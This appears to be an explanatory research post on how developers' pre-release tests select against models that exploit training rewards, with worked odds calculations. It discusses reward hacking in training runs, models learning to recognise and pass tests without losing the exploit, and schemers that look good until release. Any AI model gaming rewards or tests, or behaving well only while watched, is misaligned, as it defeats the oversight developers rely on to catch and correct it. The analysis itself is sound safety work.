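Developers test models before release and can reject or retrain the ones that behave badly, so reward alone doesn't decide which model people end up using. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as another form of selection, which often works against selection by reward. An exploit that raises a model's reward in training can keep that model from being released if a separate test exposes it.

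The Claude 4 models were the first whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. The company found several problems, including harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, and concluded that its safety training needed to improve.

Developers choose between candidate models far less often than training updates a model. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates. Companies don't publish how many candidates they compare, but even choosing one of 20 would provide at most about 4.3 bits of information, while R1-Zero's rewards could provide up to 5.3 million bits.

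Each choice can still have a large effect, because it accepts or rejects a whole model. Suppose half of all candidates exploit the reward signal, and a test rejects 90% of those and 10% of the intended-goal models. A candidate that passes is nine times as likely to be an intended-goal model as one that exploits the reward. By comparison, under the replicator rule with a step size of 0.01 and an average advantage of 0.01, it takes about 22,000 updates for reward to shift the odds ninefold in the other direction.

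Developers can use a test to choose only among the models that training produces. Four of Wong and colleagues' ten runs on easier tasks avoided widespread cheating, but no runs on the hard tasks did. A developer who repeated the training on the easier tasks would therefore need two or three runs on average to get a clean one. If only one candidate in 100 pursues the intended goal, a candidate that passes the 90% test still has about an 8% chance of doing so. Small changes to the reward gap can therefore make developers' tests much more useful by making clean runs common enough to find.

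A test becomes less informative when a developer uses its failures to guide changes to the training. The developer keeps whichever changes help models pass, and some of those will teach a model to behave well on the test without removing the exploit. If exploiting models come to pass 50% of the time instead of 10%, a pass shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.8. Rerunning the same training with new random seeds until a model passes doesn't cause this problem, and the odds for that model are still 9 to 1 in the example above.

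Mallen and Shlegeris think that training too close to the tests made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat better at recognising when it was being tested. They also warn that this kind of selection can favour schemers, which have a reason to look good until release. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers should train on some measures of alignment and reserve others, because the reserved measures determine how well they can evaluate the result. If a developer rejects a model for failing a reserved test and then adjusts the training so that the next model passes, they will need a different test for that model.
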